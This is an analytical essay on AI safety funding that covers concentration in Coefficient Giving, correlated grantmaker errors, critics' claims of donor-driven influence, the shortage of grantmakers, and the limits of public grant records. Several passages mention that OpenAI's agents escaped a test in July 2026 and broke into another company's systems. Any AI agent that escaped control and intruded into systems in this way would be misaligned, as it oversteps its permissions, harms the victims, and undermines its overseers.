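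AI safety isn't a pure monopsony, because SFF, Longview and others also make grants, but an organisation can have several funders and still depend on one. If it gets $5 million a year from Coefficient and $200,000 from SFF, it would probably have to lay off most of its staff if Coefficient stopped funding it. Whether another funder could replace its main one is a better test of its dependence than how many funders it has.

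### Two funders or one twice the size

Critics of concentration would rather have two large funders than one, even if the total given were the same. For 2027, they would prefer adding a second organisation as large and skilled as Coefficient Giving to doubling Coefficient Giving's size.

The most practical argument for a second large funder is that rejected applicants would get another chance. At the moment, one programme officer's uncertain judgement can decide whether an organisation survives. Large funders also struggle to handle grants of every size well, because a $100,000 grant to a new project needs a quick decision and a tolerance for failure, while a $100 million grant needs months of checking. A second funder would also limit the damage from a scandal or a fall in one donor's fortune. FTX supplied only a small part of the field's money, but its collapse still disrupted the field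 for months.

Grantees would also find it easier to criticise a funder if they could turn to another. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a news report on AI politics in Washington, quotes a researcher who spoke anonymously to avoid losing funding. This doesn't prove any funder would have retaliated, but fear of it is enough to keep criticism private.

Finally, if two funders took different approaches, such as making a few large grants or many small ones, outsiders could compare the results some years later. This would be especially useful in AI safety, where grantmakers get little feedback. A malaria charity can count cases, but it is hard to tell whether a policy paper made a catastrophe less likely. The comparison would therefore probably have to rely on rough signs of success, such as whether a method came into use.

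Grantees can't solve the problem just by fundraising harder, because if one funder supplies 80% of a field's money, it supplies 80% of their combined income. A charity that finds other donors may be taking money that another charity needed to rely less on the main funder. Only new money from other sources can change the overall proportions. Some people who make this case advise donors or run smaller funds, so they would benefit if donors accepted it.

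### When funders make the same mistakes

How much a second funder helps depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 100 good projects apply for money and the first funder wrongly rejects 40 of them. If those 40 then apply to a second funder that makes just as many mistakes, but for unrelated reasons, it would reject 40% of them. That would leave 16 good projects unfunded instead of 40.

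The extra 24 grants come out of the same total budget, so they are a gain only if the single funder would have spent that money on weaker projects, or left it unspent because its staff had no time to investigate more. A second funder also gives harmful projects another chance to be funded. If each funder independently accepts a harmful project 10% of the time, the chance that at least one accepts it is 19%.

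Now suppose the funders share some assumptions. For example, both distrust abstract mathematical theory, and 20 of the 100 good projects are theory projects. Each funder rejects all 20, along with a quarter of the other 80 for its own reasons. Each still makes 40 mistakes, but both now reject the 20 theory projects and 5 of the others (a quarter of a quarter of 80), which leaves 25 good projects without money instead of 16.

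The table shows how many of the 100 good projects would be rejected by every funder.

| Mistakes the funders share | One funder | Two funders | Three funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 16 | 6 |
| 20 of each funder's 40 | 40 | 25 | 21 |
| All 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If the funders make their mistakes independently, adding a third saves another ten projects. If they share half their mistakes, a third saves about four, and adding more funders with the same dislike of theory could not bring the number of projects left unfunded below 20.

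Funders can end up making the same mistakes by hiring the same people, following the same advisers or asking one another about applicants. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said that Coefficient tries to "share notes" with the OpenAI Foundation, which has also hired one of Coefficient's staff to lead its work on disease (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Sharing notes can stop two funders from paying for the same thing, but a grantmaker who hears that a respected colleague rejected a project may not look at it closely.

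New donors don't necessarily make independent decisions either. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that Coefficient's research was always meant to be "shared infrastructure" for donors with similar principles. Grantees depend less on one fortune now that other donors have joined Good Ventures, but if all these donors follow the same staff's advice, an applicant those staff reject is unlikely to get money from any of them.

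The grantmakers also have similar backgrounds. In 2025 a policy advocate who had run a grant-funded organisation looked up the AI safety grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and SFF. None seemed to have made grants at a traditional foundation, and most of those with experience had gained it inside effective altruism. Public profiles can be incomplete, and Berger says that many of Coefficient's staff come from outside the movement, although Berger's example was a vaccine developer. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a similar pattern among researchers, who built their own intellectual community outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths.

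Even so, the existing funders sometimes disagree. In 2024 SFF gave $1.1 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1.6 million to its political arm, when Open Philanthropy was funding neither. The real situation therefore probably falls in the middle row of the table, though nobody has measured how often the funders make the same mistakes.

### Why an outside donor might do better

A donor can take advantage of gaps left by the largest funder without being a better judge of projects. An evaluator in SFF's 2024 round made this argument soon after Good Ventures stopped supporting some kinds of work. Organisations in those areas could no longer apply to the largest funder. The evaluator guessed that these organisations could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and that they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as cost-effective as other applicants to get a grant.

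Suppose the least valuable grant Good Ventures still makes does 10 units of good per dollar, while projects it can't support would do 20. An outside donor with poorer judgement might choose projects worth only 15, and would still do more good than Good Ventures would with the same extra dollar. Coefficient has similarly said that it can typically point outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, meaning the ones that only just qualify. Coefficient has a reason to be optimistic because it wants to attract other donors, but it is also conceding that its main client leaves good projects unfunded.

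The reason Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, didn't fund a project matters a great deal. Foundations can't contribute to political campaigns, and some think tanks outside the United States don't want to appear to be under American influence. Open Philanthropy had also struggled to hire enough people to investigate technical research, and could easily miss individuals or new organisations that needed less than $250,000. None of these reasons suggests that the work is bad. But if experienced staff studied a project and thought it was weak, there may be a good reason for the gap. Open Philanthropy rejected most applications in agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoning, for this kind of reason, so a donor who supports that work has to believe Open Philanthropy was wrong about it.

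Small donors can also act like angel investors, paying for a project's first year so that a larger funder can take over if it goes well. This works only if the larger funder is willing, so it is less help to projects in areas that Good Ventures has ruled out.

The argument also weakens as more people act on it, because the first donors can fund the best neglected projects and leave weaker ones for later donors. The SFF evaluator expected other donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, so the 2024 estimates may now be too high.

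### The charge of manufactured influence

By contrast, critics outside the field think a few rich donors have used their money to create a movement and buy political influence. A second Coefficient Giving would presumably make this worse.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, made this case in the Techdirt article *2023*, published in December 2023. The article used public grant records to trace about half a billion dollars from effective altruist funders to work on existential risk from AI. It also examined the funding of the organisations behind two famous open letters. FLI's letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the Center for AI Safety's compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Weiss-Blatt attributed nearly 90% of FLI's funds to Elon Musk and over 90% of the Center's to Open Philanthropy.

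The figure for FLI can't be right for its whole history, because the cryptocurrency it received in 2021 was worth far more than Musk's $10 million. But the grant records do show that a few donors paid for a large part of the field. Weiss-Blatt called the field a well-oiled "x-risk machine" and referred to an "influence operation", but the records don't show that donors asked for either letter or that money changed the signatories' minds. Weiss-Blatt also noted that many people who signed the pause letter didn't believe in existential risk and had other worries about AI. A year later, Techdirt's *2024* repeated the charge that the movement was top-down rather than grassroots.

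David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, took up Weiss-Blatt's research in November 2025. Roytburg reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025) that Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its "propaganda money". The evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including their press, politics and recent economic growth, so the poll can't show what the donors' money did.

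Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. That reply was stronger in 2025 than it is now. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Donors may have helped to spread this fear, but people had other reasons for it. By then, the heads of leading AI companies were giving similar warnings, and OpenAI's own agents had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems.

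Press investigations have found more direct links to government. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quotes an October 2023 report on the "sprawling web" of influence that Open Philanthropy had built in Washington. It included the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in government offices. Funding the people who advise politicians plausibly gives a donor influence, whatever the donor intends. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a similar process over a longer period, in which wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. This produced a supply of staff for AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

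The critics disagree about the motive. Naked Capitalism thought the fellowships were meant to protect the profits of established AI companies and their investors, while Sacks thinks the same funders are trying to turn the public against AI. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement is too close to the companies to oppose them. The same grants can't be good evidence for all three theories. To choose between them, a critic would need more evidence, such as instructions from a donor or a pattern of grants that makes sense under only one theory.

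In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to help slow automated AI development. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), published in the *Stanford Review*, a student publication, reported that two non-profits had helped to organise the letter. A leader of one had worked at Longview, and SFF had given money to the other. Wang inferred a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists. These links could explain how the organisers knew one another and why they could act within a week of the news about OpenAI's agents. But people who share a concern often have the same employers and donors, and Wang's other evidence included an account on an effective altruism forum and a talk given ten years earlier.

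Sociologists have made a more careful version of the complaint. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published an ethnography of the AI safety community in the peer-reviewed journal *First Monday* in 2024. They studied its career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to Princeton CITP, the centre where the team began the work, members of the community have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a lasting voice in debates about AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the ethnography to warn that a small group has unusual influence over policy, and that people who rely heavily on trust and reputation may all come to think alike.

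On this account, a few donors could shape a field without planning to, by supporting people whose views they found convincing, who would then train and recommend others. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) attributes much of the AI safety field's direction to effective altruism, and its analysis of more than 6,000 papers found only weak links between researchers in AI safety and AI ethics. Separate funding may have contributed to that division, but the two groups also started with different questions.

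### The funders' reply

Open Philanthropy replied to Sacks that it valued technological progress, that leaders of both parties shared its concerns, and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks. Adelstein added that Weiss-Blatt's map contained hundreds of organisations, which might use similar language without coordinating. Some rich people's belief in a danger is also no evidence that the danger is imaginary.

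Others have accused the critics of running a campaign of their own. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected over 10,000 posts from September 2026 and found that many of the most active accounts belonged to people or groups linked to the AI industry or the White House. Johnston accepts that AI safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism too. The study started with accounts that were already promoting the attacks, so it can't show how many critics in general have such links. Some of those accounts had no known industry ties. Shared donors are also no better evidence of a conspiracy among the critics than among safety groups.

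Berger offers a more ambitious defence, accepting that donors have influence and arguing that they should use it. Berger thinks philanthropy is the right way to pay for causes that have a strong ethical case but might never win a majority vote or attract paying customers. It can also build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and regulators may later hire the people it has trained. Berger's example is Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit that Coefficient helped start and gave $36 million in November 2025. OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the July 2026 break-in.

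That is a good argument for paying for research that nobody else will fund. It is less convincing for grants that help staff the government, since voters can't remove a donor whose judgement is poor. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes an international body to watch for AI systems escaping human control, acknowledges that philanthropists aren't democratically accountable and that AI safety donors bring their own assumptions about the risks. It still recommends philanthropists as the body's main source of money because they can be independent of the AI companies.

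## The case for large specialist funders

Coefficient Giving and its critics both want AI safety to have more large donors, but they disagree about what the field lacks most. Supporters of large specialist funders think the field has plenty of money but a serious shortage of people who know how to give it away. Spreading the same money across more funders wouldn't create more of these people, and a large organisation may be the best place to train them.

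### What specialists add to a grant

Few donors could judge whether a new method for reading a model's internal workings is promising, or whether politicians would take a think tank's founder seriously. A large funder can employ a specialist in each subject, and its staff can learn from earlier grants. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI governance and policy team, points out in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that Coefficient has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and has private information about how grantees performed. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS that Coefficient relies on the judgement of expert grantmakers because they are closest to the work.

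Coefficient's staff say that deciding on applications is only part of the job. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025), Jake Mendel, who joined the technical team in late 2024, describes spending most of the time trying to get better proposals by writing calls for research, suggesting topics to researchers and encouraging applicants to be more ambitious. Theorem's founders say they would probably never have aimed so high without Mendel's $1 million grant.

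A colleague credited Mendel with opening up two areas, alignment theory and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Because Mendel knew these subjects, the team's call for research attracted better proposals, and Mendel could assess them faster and defend the unusual ones to senior staff. On large grants, a generalist often handled questions such as whether the applicant had a sound board of directors, while someone making grants alone has to assess both the research and the organisation.

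Grantmakers also advise the organisations they fund. 80,000 Hours describes how Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and Hazell's advice and grant persuaded it to go ahead. Another grantmaker travelled abroad to persuade a researcher to leave a company and help run a safety organisation.

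If nobody suitable applies, staff can look for a founder. Muehlhauser's team identifies a gap, outlines an organisation that could fill it, and recruits someone to lead it. Its ideas include a scorecard comparing AI companies and technology for checking whether parties to an AI agreement comply. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the team advertised for recruiters to help with these searches and offered $5,000 for a successful referral.

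Most of these accounts come from the grantmakers themselves, who naturally remember their successes. Hazell's best-known example is MATS, which got its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project with five fellows and no permanent staff. It now trains about 100 people at a time. But one commenter on Muehlhauser's article called the same funder's 2017 grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Mendel reports that the technical team tripled both its staff and its grants in a year and, by its own judgement, had about the same impact per dollar.

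### Too few people to give the money away

Muehlhauser thinks that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety over the next several years, and that most of this money depends on a tiny number of advisers. A new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hires one fewer person, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

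Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. Hazell spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. Adding programme leaders and advisers brings the total to 70 to 90.

If 30 to 60 grantmakers direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million. At Coefficient's 2025 average of about $1.8 million per grant, each would make 9 to 19 grants, on top of reviewing the applications they reject. The workload may well be heavier. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, reports that Coefficient alone was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI work that year. By its own count, it had committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million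 in August 2026 alone.

Coefficient's own figures for individual staff vary widely. Its spring 2026 hiring notice gives an average of at least $10 million a year, far below Muehlhauser's figure for a new hire. Mendel's team had three investigators when it expected to make over $140 million in grants in 2025, about $47 million each. These figures also overstate what one more person would add, since colleagues would have made some of the grants anyway. Muehlhauser says the rest of the money is usually delayed by a year, not lost. That delay matters most if transformative AI is only a few years away, as many of Coefficient's staff believe.

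80,000 Hours reaches a conclusion similar to Muehlhauser's after hearing from several worried funders. It argues that even if annual giving only doubled from its 2026 level, the field would need dozens more grantmakers. Its strongest evidence is about timing and comes from Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient. She describes two researchers who left a major AI company to start an organisation with Coefficient's money. Both had other job offers, and Brewer thinks Coefficient would probably have lost them if it had decided more slowly.

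Marcus Abramovitch, the Manifund regrantor, questioned the shortage of grantmakers in a reply to Muehlhauser. He estimated that 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety and 50 make grants, which is one grantmaker for every 28 workers. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker covers only about three organisations. Many of the 1,400 also work for companies or governments and don't need grants.

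A Coefficient grantmaker answered that the relevant number was how many people could work in the field if someone funded them. Abramovitch wasn't convinced, because by some definitions that number includes nearly everyone. If money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, some grantmakers might do more good by running projects themselves.

Aaron Scher, another commenter, thought the need for more grantmakers depended on whether they can create good projects that would not otherwise exist. If so, even a field with too few strong applicants needs more grantmakers; otherwise, new ones will just compete to fund the same organisations. Muehlhauser reports strong success in finding founders, but Scher wanted much more evidence, and Hazell says many of the best examples are too sensitive to publish.

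### Starting an organisation at full size

In July 2026 Coefficient announced its largest AI safety grant, up to $160 million for Resolution, a new non-profit. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was previously chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. Its researchers use AI to speed up mathematical and experimental work on alignment, and hope either to make AI systems safe with much higher confidence or to find out why that is hard.

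Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution consists of a $108 million base grant and another $52 million that depends on successful hiring and the need for computing power, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) puts the total at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a non-profit.

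The base grant alone equals SFF's main 2026 round ($63 million) and Lightcone Commons' expected first round ($45 million) combined. To match it, smaller donors would have to combine their money and spend almost all of it on one untested organisation. The full $160 million is less than a sixth of Coefficient's planned AI commitments for 2026, so Coefficient can take this risk and still fund other approaches.

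A funder this large can also act quickly. Resolution's founders had their grant confirmed six weeks after they first spoke to Coefficient. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, got approval in 12 days for an initial $10 million to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient had shortened its procedures by then, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

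Large grants also let established organisations keep skilled people available for unexpected work. After the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, Redwood Research's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Coefficient staff have since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. That is more than twice what Coefficient gave Epoch in the previous four years.

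Some of the expertise that a large grant pays for was already in the field. Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defends philanthropy partly on the grounds that government AI safety institutes struggle to keep their staff, but Resolution recruited several of its founders from the British institute's alignment team. Its salaries are well above normal non-profit and academic pay. The founders may do better work at Resolution, but the British government has lost some of the expertise it had built up.

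### Coefficient's call for more funders

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) asks other donors to join the field, partly because Coefficient makes mistakes. Coefficient admits that it was slow to respond when advances in AI made technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that AISTOF had already been funding some of that research independently. It also thinks the field gets too little money, since climate philanthropy received roughly 20 times as much.

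Policy organisations especially need several funders, because people judge them partly by who pays them. A conservative group is more credible with conservative donors, and a group working on European law benefits from European ones. According to Coefficient, many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source.

A limit on Good Ventures' share of an organisation's budget can create what Coefficient calls an implicit match. Suppose an institute accepts no more than half its budget from Good Ventures and has raised $2 million elsewhere. It can take $2 million from Good Ventures, for a total of $4 million. If a new donor gives $500,000, the institute can accept another $500,000 from Good Ventures, so its budget grows by $1 million.

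The size of the match depends on the limit. If Good Ventures may supply at most a share *s* of the budget, each outside dollar allows it to add up to *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars. That is one dollar if the limit is half the budget and 50 cents if it is a third. The match works only if Good Ventures has reached the limit and wants to give more. If the new donor leaves, the institute has to replace that $500,000 or give up the same amount from Good Ventures.

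Coefficient has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches. In either case, the donor does twice as much good only if Good Ventures' extra dollar would otherwise have achieved nothing. If that dollar would have gone to an equally good project, the match redirects it without increasing its impact. The offer is more valuable during a staff shortage, because the matching dollar might otherwise have sat unspent for a year.

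FAR AI has a broader funding base. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among FAR AI's main supporters, and these funders have separate ways of choosing grants. Resolution, by contrast, started with Coefficient as its only funder, through Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. It hopes to raise money from several sources once it has results, but until then it is another organisation that depends on Coefficient.

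### One large employer or many small ones

A shortage of grantmakers is in some ways a reason to have fewer funders. Two funders that investigate the same applicant separately use twice as much staff time as one would. They may also compete to hire the same people. Hazell left Coefficient for the Astralis Foundation in 2026, which helped Astralis but did not increase the total number of grantmakers. A large employer can have new staff work alongside experienced ones, and Muehlhauser says several people hired straight from university were soon directing large sums.

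But Coefficient can't hire everyone who might be good at the job. More than 1,500 people applied for at least ten openings in its spring 2026 round. Muehlhauser says that Coefficient often hires fewer people than planned because too few applicants meet its standard, and that its managers have little time to supervise more. Mendel worries about the long-term effects of lowering that standard much but concedes that Coefficient may have struck the wrong balance. Another funder with its own managers and a different idea of a good candidate could hire some of the people Coefficient rejects.

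Part-time work could bring in still more grantmakers. One commenter on Mendel's article had listed about ten promising grantmakers, many of whom didn't want to leave their research but would have considered regranting. SFF already depends on part-time evaluators. One of them, the writer Scott Alexander, asked Muehlhauser why Coefficient needed so many more full-time staff when SFF's evaluators could direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Alexander named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that could each use another $10 million.

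Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation might still be short of money because it wants other funders, because its extra spending falls below Coefficient's funding bar (the lowest value per dollar at which it will make a grant), or because Coefficient's staff haven't had time to look at it again. He added that his team would use most of its new staff time for strategy and finding founders, which take much longer than responding to applications.

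If Muehlhauser is right, the shortage supports both models. Starting an organisation can require months of searching, which a large team is better placed to do. But part-time evaluators can top up the budgets of good organisations that Coefficient hasn't had time to reconsider. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient tell SFF why it had left each funding gap, so that SFF's evaluators wouldn't mistake a lack of staff time for a negative judgement of the organisation.

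Funders could also divide the work of developing a project among different people. Sophie Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, argues that applicants now have to identify a problem, design a project and show that they are the right person to run it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, pays $10,000 for a proposal it publishes, even if the author doesn't want to carry it out. It then helps find someone to lead the project and introduces it to funders.

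A simpler answer to the shortage is to investigate grants less. Hazell thinks funders are already doing this, and Coefficient has deliberately shortened its investigations. That saves staff time but weakens the argument from expertise, because each grant gets less of the expert attention that is supposed to justify a large specialist staff.

### How deep the expertise goes

The policy advocate who found in 2025 that AI safety grantmakers had almost no traditional foundation experience also doubted that they could have learned the job through practice. The advocate pointed out on the EA Forum that AI governance grantmakers rarely learn whether a grant worked. They may therefore learn less from ten years of grants than a health funder would from ten years of malaria grants.

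The advocate wanted funders to publish scoring rules, like those used for public grants to homelessness services. Under one system, a housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing the number of apartments it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. When Open Philanthropy rejected the advocate's own organisation by email, it expressed doubts about the group's political abilities but gave no scores or benchmarks.

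An advocate whose organisation has just lost its funding isn't a neutral judge, and counting apartments is much easier than measuring progress in AI policy. Groups might also try to raise their scores by, for example, arranging pointless meetings with congressional staff. But the advocate would let grantmakers overrule a score if they wrote down why. Even rough written predictions would give funders something to check later, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that funders now rely heavily on rules of thumb and gut feeling.

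The criticism is most serious for political grants. The advocate counted about four people on the grantmaking teams with a research background for every one with political advocacy experience, so the teams may have favoured the kind of work they knew. Coefficient has since hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. A commenter on Mendel's article also criticised Coefficient's technical staff. The commenter thought most of its grantmakers lacked a detailed understanding of the hardest alignment problems, and that one more person who had it could roughly double the amount of well-directed money.

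These are good reasons to doubt how much expertise the current staff have, but they don't show that expertise is unimportant. The advocate mainly proposed that the large funders hire at least ten experienced political advocates and ten grantmakers from traditional foundations. Coefficient could afford that far more easily than a small fund run by part-time managers.

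## What public grant records show and what they miss

No official body keeps a register of AI safety grants. Finding out who funded what means combining funders' lists, tax returns and recipients' announcements, or relying on volunteers who have already done so. These sources often disagree, partly because some record recommendations or awards and others record payments.

### Funders' own lists

Coefficient Giving keeps a separate database for each of its funds. According to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, these contain the "vast majority" of its grants, and staff usually add an entry within a few months. They may wait longer so that a grantee can announce the grant first, and they sometimes put several similar grants in one entry. In rare cases they leave a grant out because publicity could endanger the grantee or make its work much less effective.

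An earlier version of the policy, Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, explains that some grantees work on contentious political issues and that opponents could use published grant information to prepare against them. Some AI policy work is contentious in this way, but outsiders can't tell how much of it is missing from the records. In 2023 Open Philanthropy also stopped naming most individuals who received grants and removed some names from older pages. It kept the amounts, so totals didn't change, but it became harder to see whether several grants had gone to the same person.

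Each entry in the old database gave a title, an organisation, a focus area, an amount and a date. Anyone adding up AI grants had to rely heavily on the focus area. On one page of 25 entries from spring 2025, Open Philanthropy filed four grants worth $3.6 million under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". It filed three others under capacity building, although they were plainly for AI work: $2.34 million for AI fellowships at ERA, $1 million for a programme that trains alignment engineers, and $18,309 for the Oxford AI Safety Initiative's office. A search for the AI label would have missed almost half of the money in these seven grants. It would also have included $2.32 million to Global Shield for advocacy on catastrophic risks in general.

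Coefficient now sorts its grants by fund, which causes a similar problem. The $409 million that Manifund reports for 2025 combines $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund with $85.0 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks, whose grants may not all concern AI. Totals can also change by millions of dollars months after the year ends. In the second half of September 2026, the second figure fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, presumably because staff had changed the date or category of some grants.

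EA Funds' *Grants Database* listed 1,591 grants from its four funds in spring 2026. Each entry gives the fund, the grantee, the amount and a short description of the project, and anyone can download the whole list. The database largely replaced payout reports, in which fund managers explained why they made each grant. EA Funds thought the reports were excellent but wanted managers to spend the time evaluating applications instead. Readers can now find out more quickly what a fund supported, but they often can't tell why.

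The database covers only public grants. In November 2021, EA Funds told applicants that they could opt out of public reporting, because several people had not applied for fear of it. For example, someone seeking money for mental health support might not want a future employer to know. A donor replied that this was the kind of grant they would want to know about before giving, and suggested publishing totals for each type of private grant without names. One manager liked the idea but thought some grantees would object even to that. Other donors raised the issue again after FTX collapsed.

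Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, who managed the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), reported that 52 grantees asked for their grants not to be reported publicly between January 2022 and April 2023. These grantees received $1.41 million, about 12% of what the fund paid out. An interim head of EA Funds had assured donors that EA Funds referred private grants to private funders, but the LTFF referred only two applications elsewhere in those 16 months.

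The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a table listing each grant's round, funder, organisation, amount, purpose and the charity that legally receives the money. The amounts are recommendations, and when the fund announced its 2025 total, only $6.15 million had reached grantees, all through Speculation Grants. The matching pledges depended on donations that grantees might not raise. The fund also warned that some grants might fall through if they were too difficult to arrange, and that it might add others later.

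SFF's 2026 total has already changed from $64.58 million to $63.13 million. In October SFF withdrew one recommendation and removed the recipient from the list, although it had already paid that person a Speculation Grant. The list can therefore include money SFF never pays and omit money it has paid.

Manifund, one of the smallest funders, publishes the most detailed record. Its *Where regrantors give* lists the regrantor, project, amount and month for every grant, often with the regrantor's reasons, and includes grants as small as $50. The 146 grants it files under 2025 run from April 2025 to June 2026, and they include $365,000 that five regrantors gave the research group Forethought in February 2026. Copying its year labels into a calendar-year list would therefore put the 2026 grants in the wrong year.

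### Tax returns

American non-profits file a public return each year, called Form 990, or Form 990-PF for private foundations. The law requires these returns, so they can reveal grants that a funder chose not to publicise. A private foundation has to list every grant it paid, and a charity has to list the American organisations to which it gave more than $5,000.

Tax returns are less help in tracing Coefficient Giving's grants, because its partners generally pay them. Besides Good Ventures, Coefficient uses the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust, which run donor-advised funds for many clients. These two organisations' returns list the charities they paid but not which client recommended each payment. SFF also has a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley foundation, so a payment from there to a safety organisation could have come from Good Ventures,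 Tallinn, or an unrelated donor.

The recipient's name can also mislead, because many small projects receive grants through a fiscal sponsor. In SFF's 2026 list, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is the receiving charity for itself and six projects, including the Oxford China Policy Lab and a research laboratory at the University of Chicago. Tax returns would show these seven recipients as one charity.

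Returns also come out long after the grants they report. A non-profit has four and a half months after its financial year ends to file its return, and can get another six. If a foundation made a grant in January 2025, the public might not learn of it until November 2026. Returns for the 2026 calendar year aren't due until May 2027.

Candid, an American non-profit that collects data on charities, compiles tax returns and funders' own data into a searchable database. A machine-learning model trained to copy the choices of Candid's expert staff assigns subjects to the grants. Candid's *Grants data fact sheet* says the model uses the grant's description, and uses its title and programme area only if the funder shared them directly. Many descriptions on tax returns are little more than "for general support", so the model may have nothing that links the grant to AI.

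British donors don't file Form 990. GrantNav, a search engine for UK grants, includes only funders that publish their data in a particular format, so it leaves out anyone who gives privately.

### Announcements by donors and recipients

Some funding becomes public because a recipient or donor announces it. By 1 November 2026, Lightcone Commons had published no list of grantees for its first round, but Manifold Markets, a forecasting website, had already announced its own grant of $275,000. Manifund reports that the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's pooled fund, does not list amounts for individual backers, but OpenAI disclosed its own $7.5 million contribution in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

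Recipients also announce totals. FAR AI reported its 2025 donor commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. SFF's list accounts for at most $919,000 of that total, $719,000 of which depended on matching. Comparing a recipient's total with funders' lists is a good way to find out how much money the lists miss. It works best for larger organisations, since few recipients announce a $5,000 grant.

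For most organisations, the public can see the large grants but not who gave the rest of the money. MIRI, which has a long public list of donors, is an exception.

### Databases that combine the records

Vipul Naik began building the Donations List Website in January 2017, with help from Issa Rice. It covers individuals and foundations that have made their donations public or agreed to share them. Rice's *Donations List Website tutorial and request for feedback* describes a page for each donor, each recipient and each pair of the two. The site separates money that an adviser influenced from money that a donor gave. It also compares the sum that GiveWell claims to have moved with the sum that donors and charities account for.

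Combining records lets people answer questions that they couldn't answer from a single funder's list. To find out how much of Open Philanthropy's money reached MIRI indirectly, Rice looked for organisations that had received money from Open Philanthropy and given some to MIRI, and for people who worked at organisations Open Philanthropy funded and had donated to MIRI. Another user traced their own funding to its original source so that they could be open about it with people outside effective altruism.

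The site depends on a few people's spare time. Rice conceded that its cause labels were ad hoc, that the same cause sometimes appeared under different names, and that the update schedule was "somewhat arbitrary".

Manifund launched a larger database, Trace, in August 2026 because its staff kept running into the same questions in other projects, such as how much an organisation had raised and when. *Announcing Trace* said the database covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, with over 4,500 grants and over 700 funders. By 1 November it covered $3.5 billion, with over 4,900 grants and over 800 funders. The total rose by a quarter while the number of grants rose by less than a tenth, so much of the increase must have come from unusually large grants or new estimates.

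Manifund takes the data from more than twenty sources, including funders' databases, Form 990s, recipients' disclosures, Naik's website and an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's list. Software collects most of it. Anyone can download the data, inspect the code or suggest a correction.

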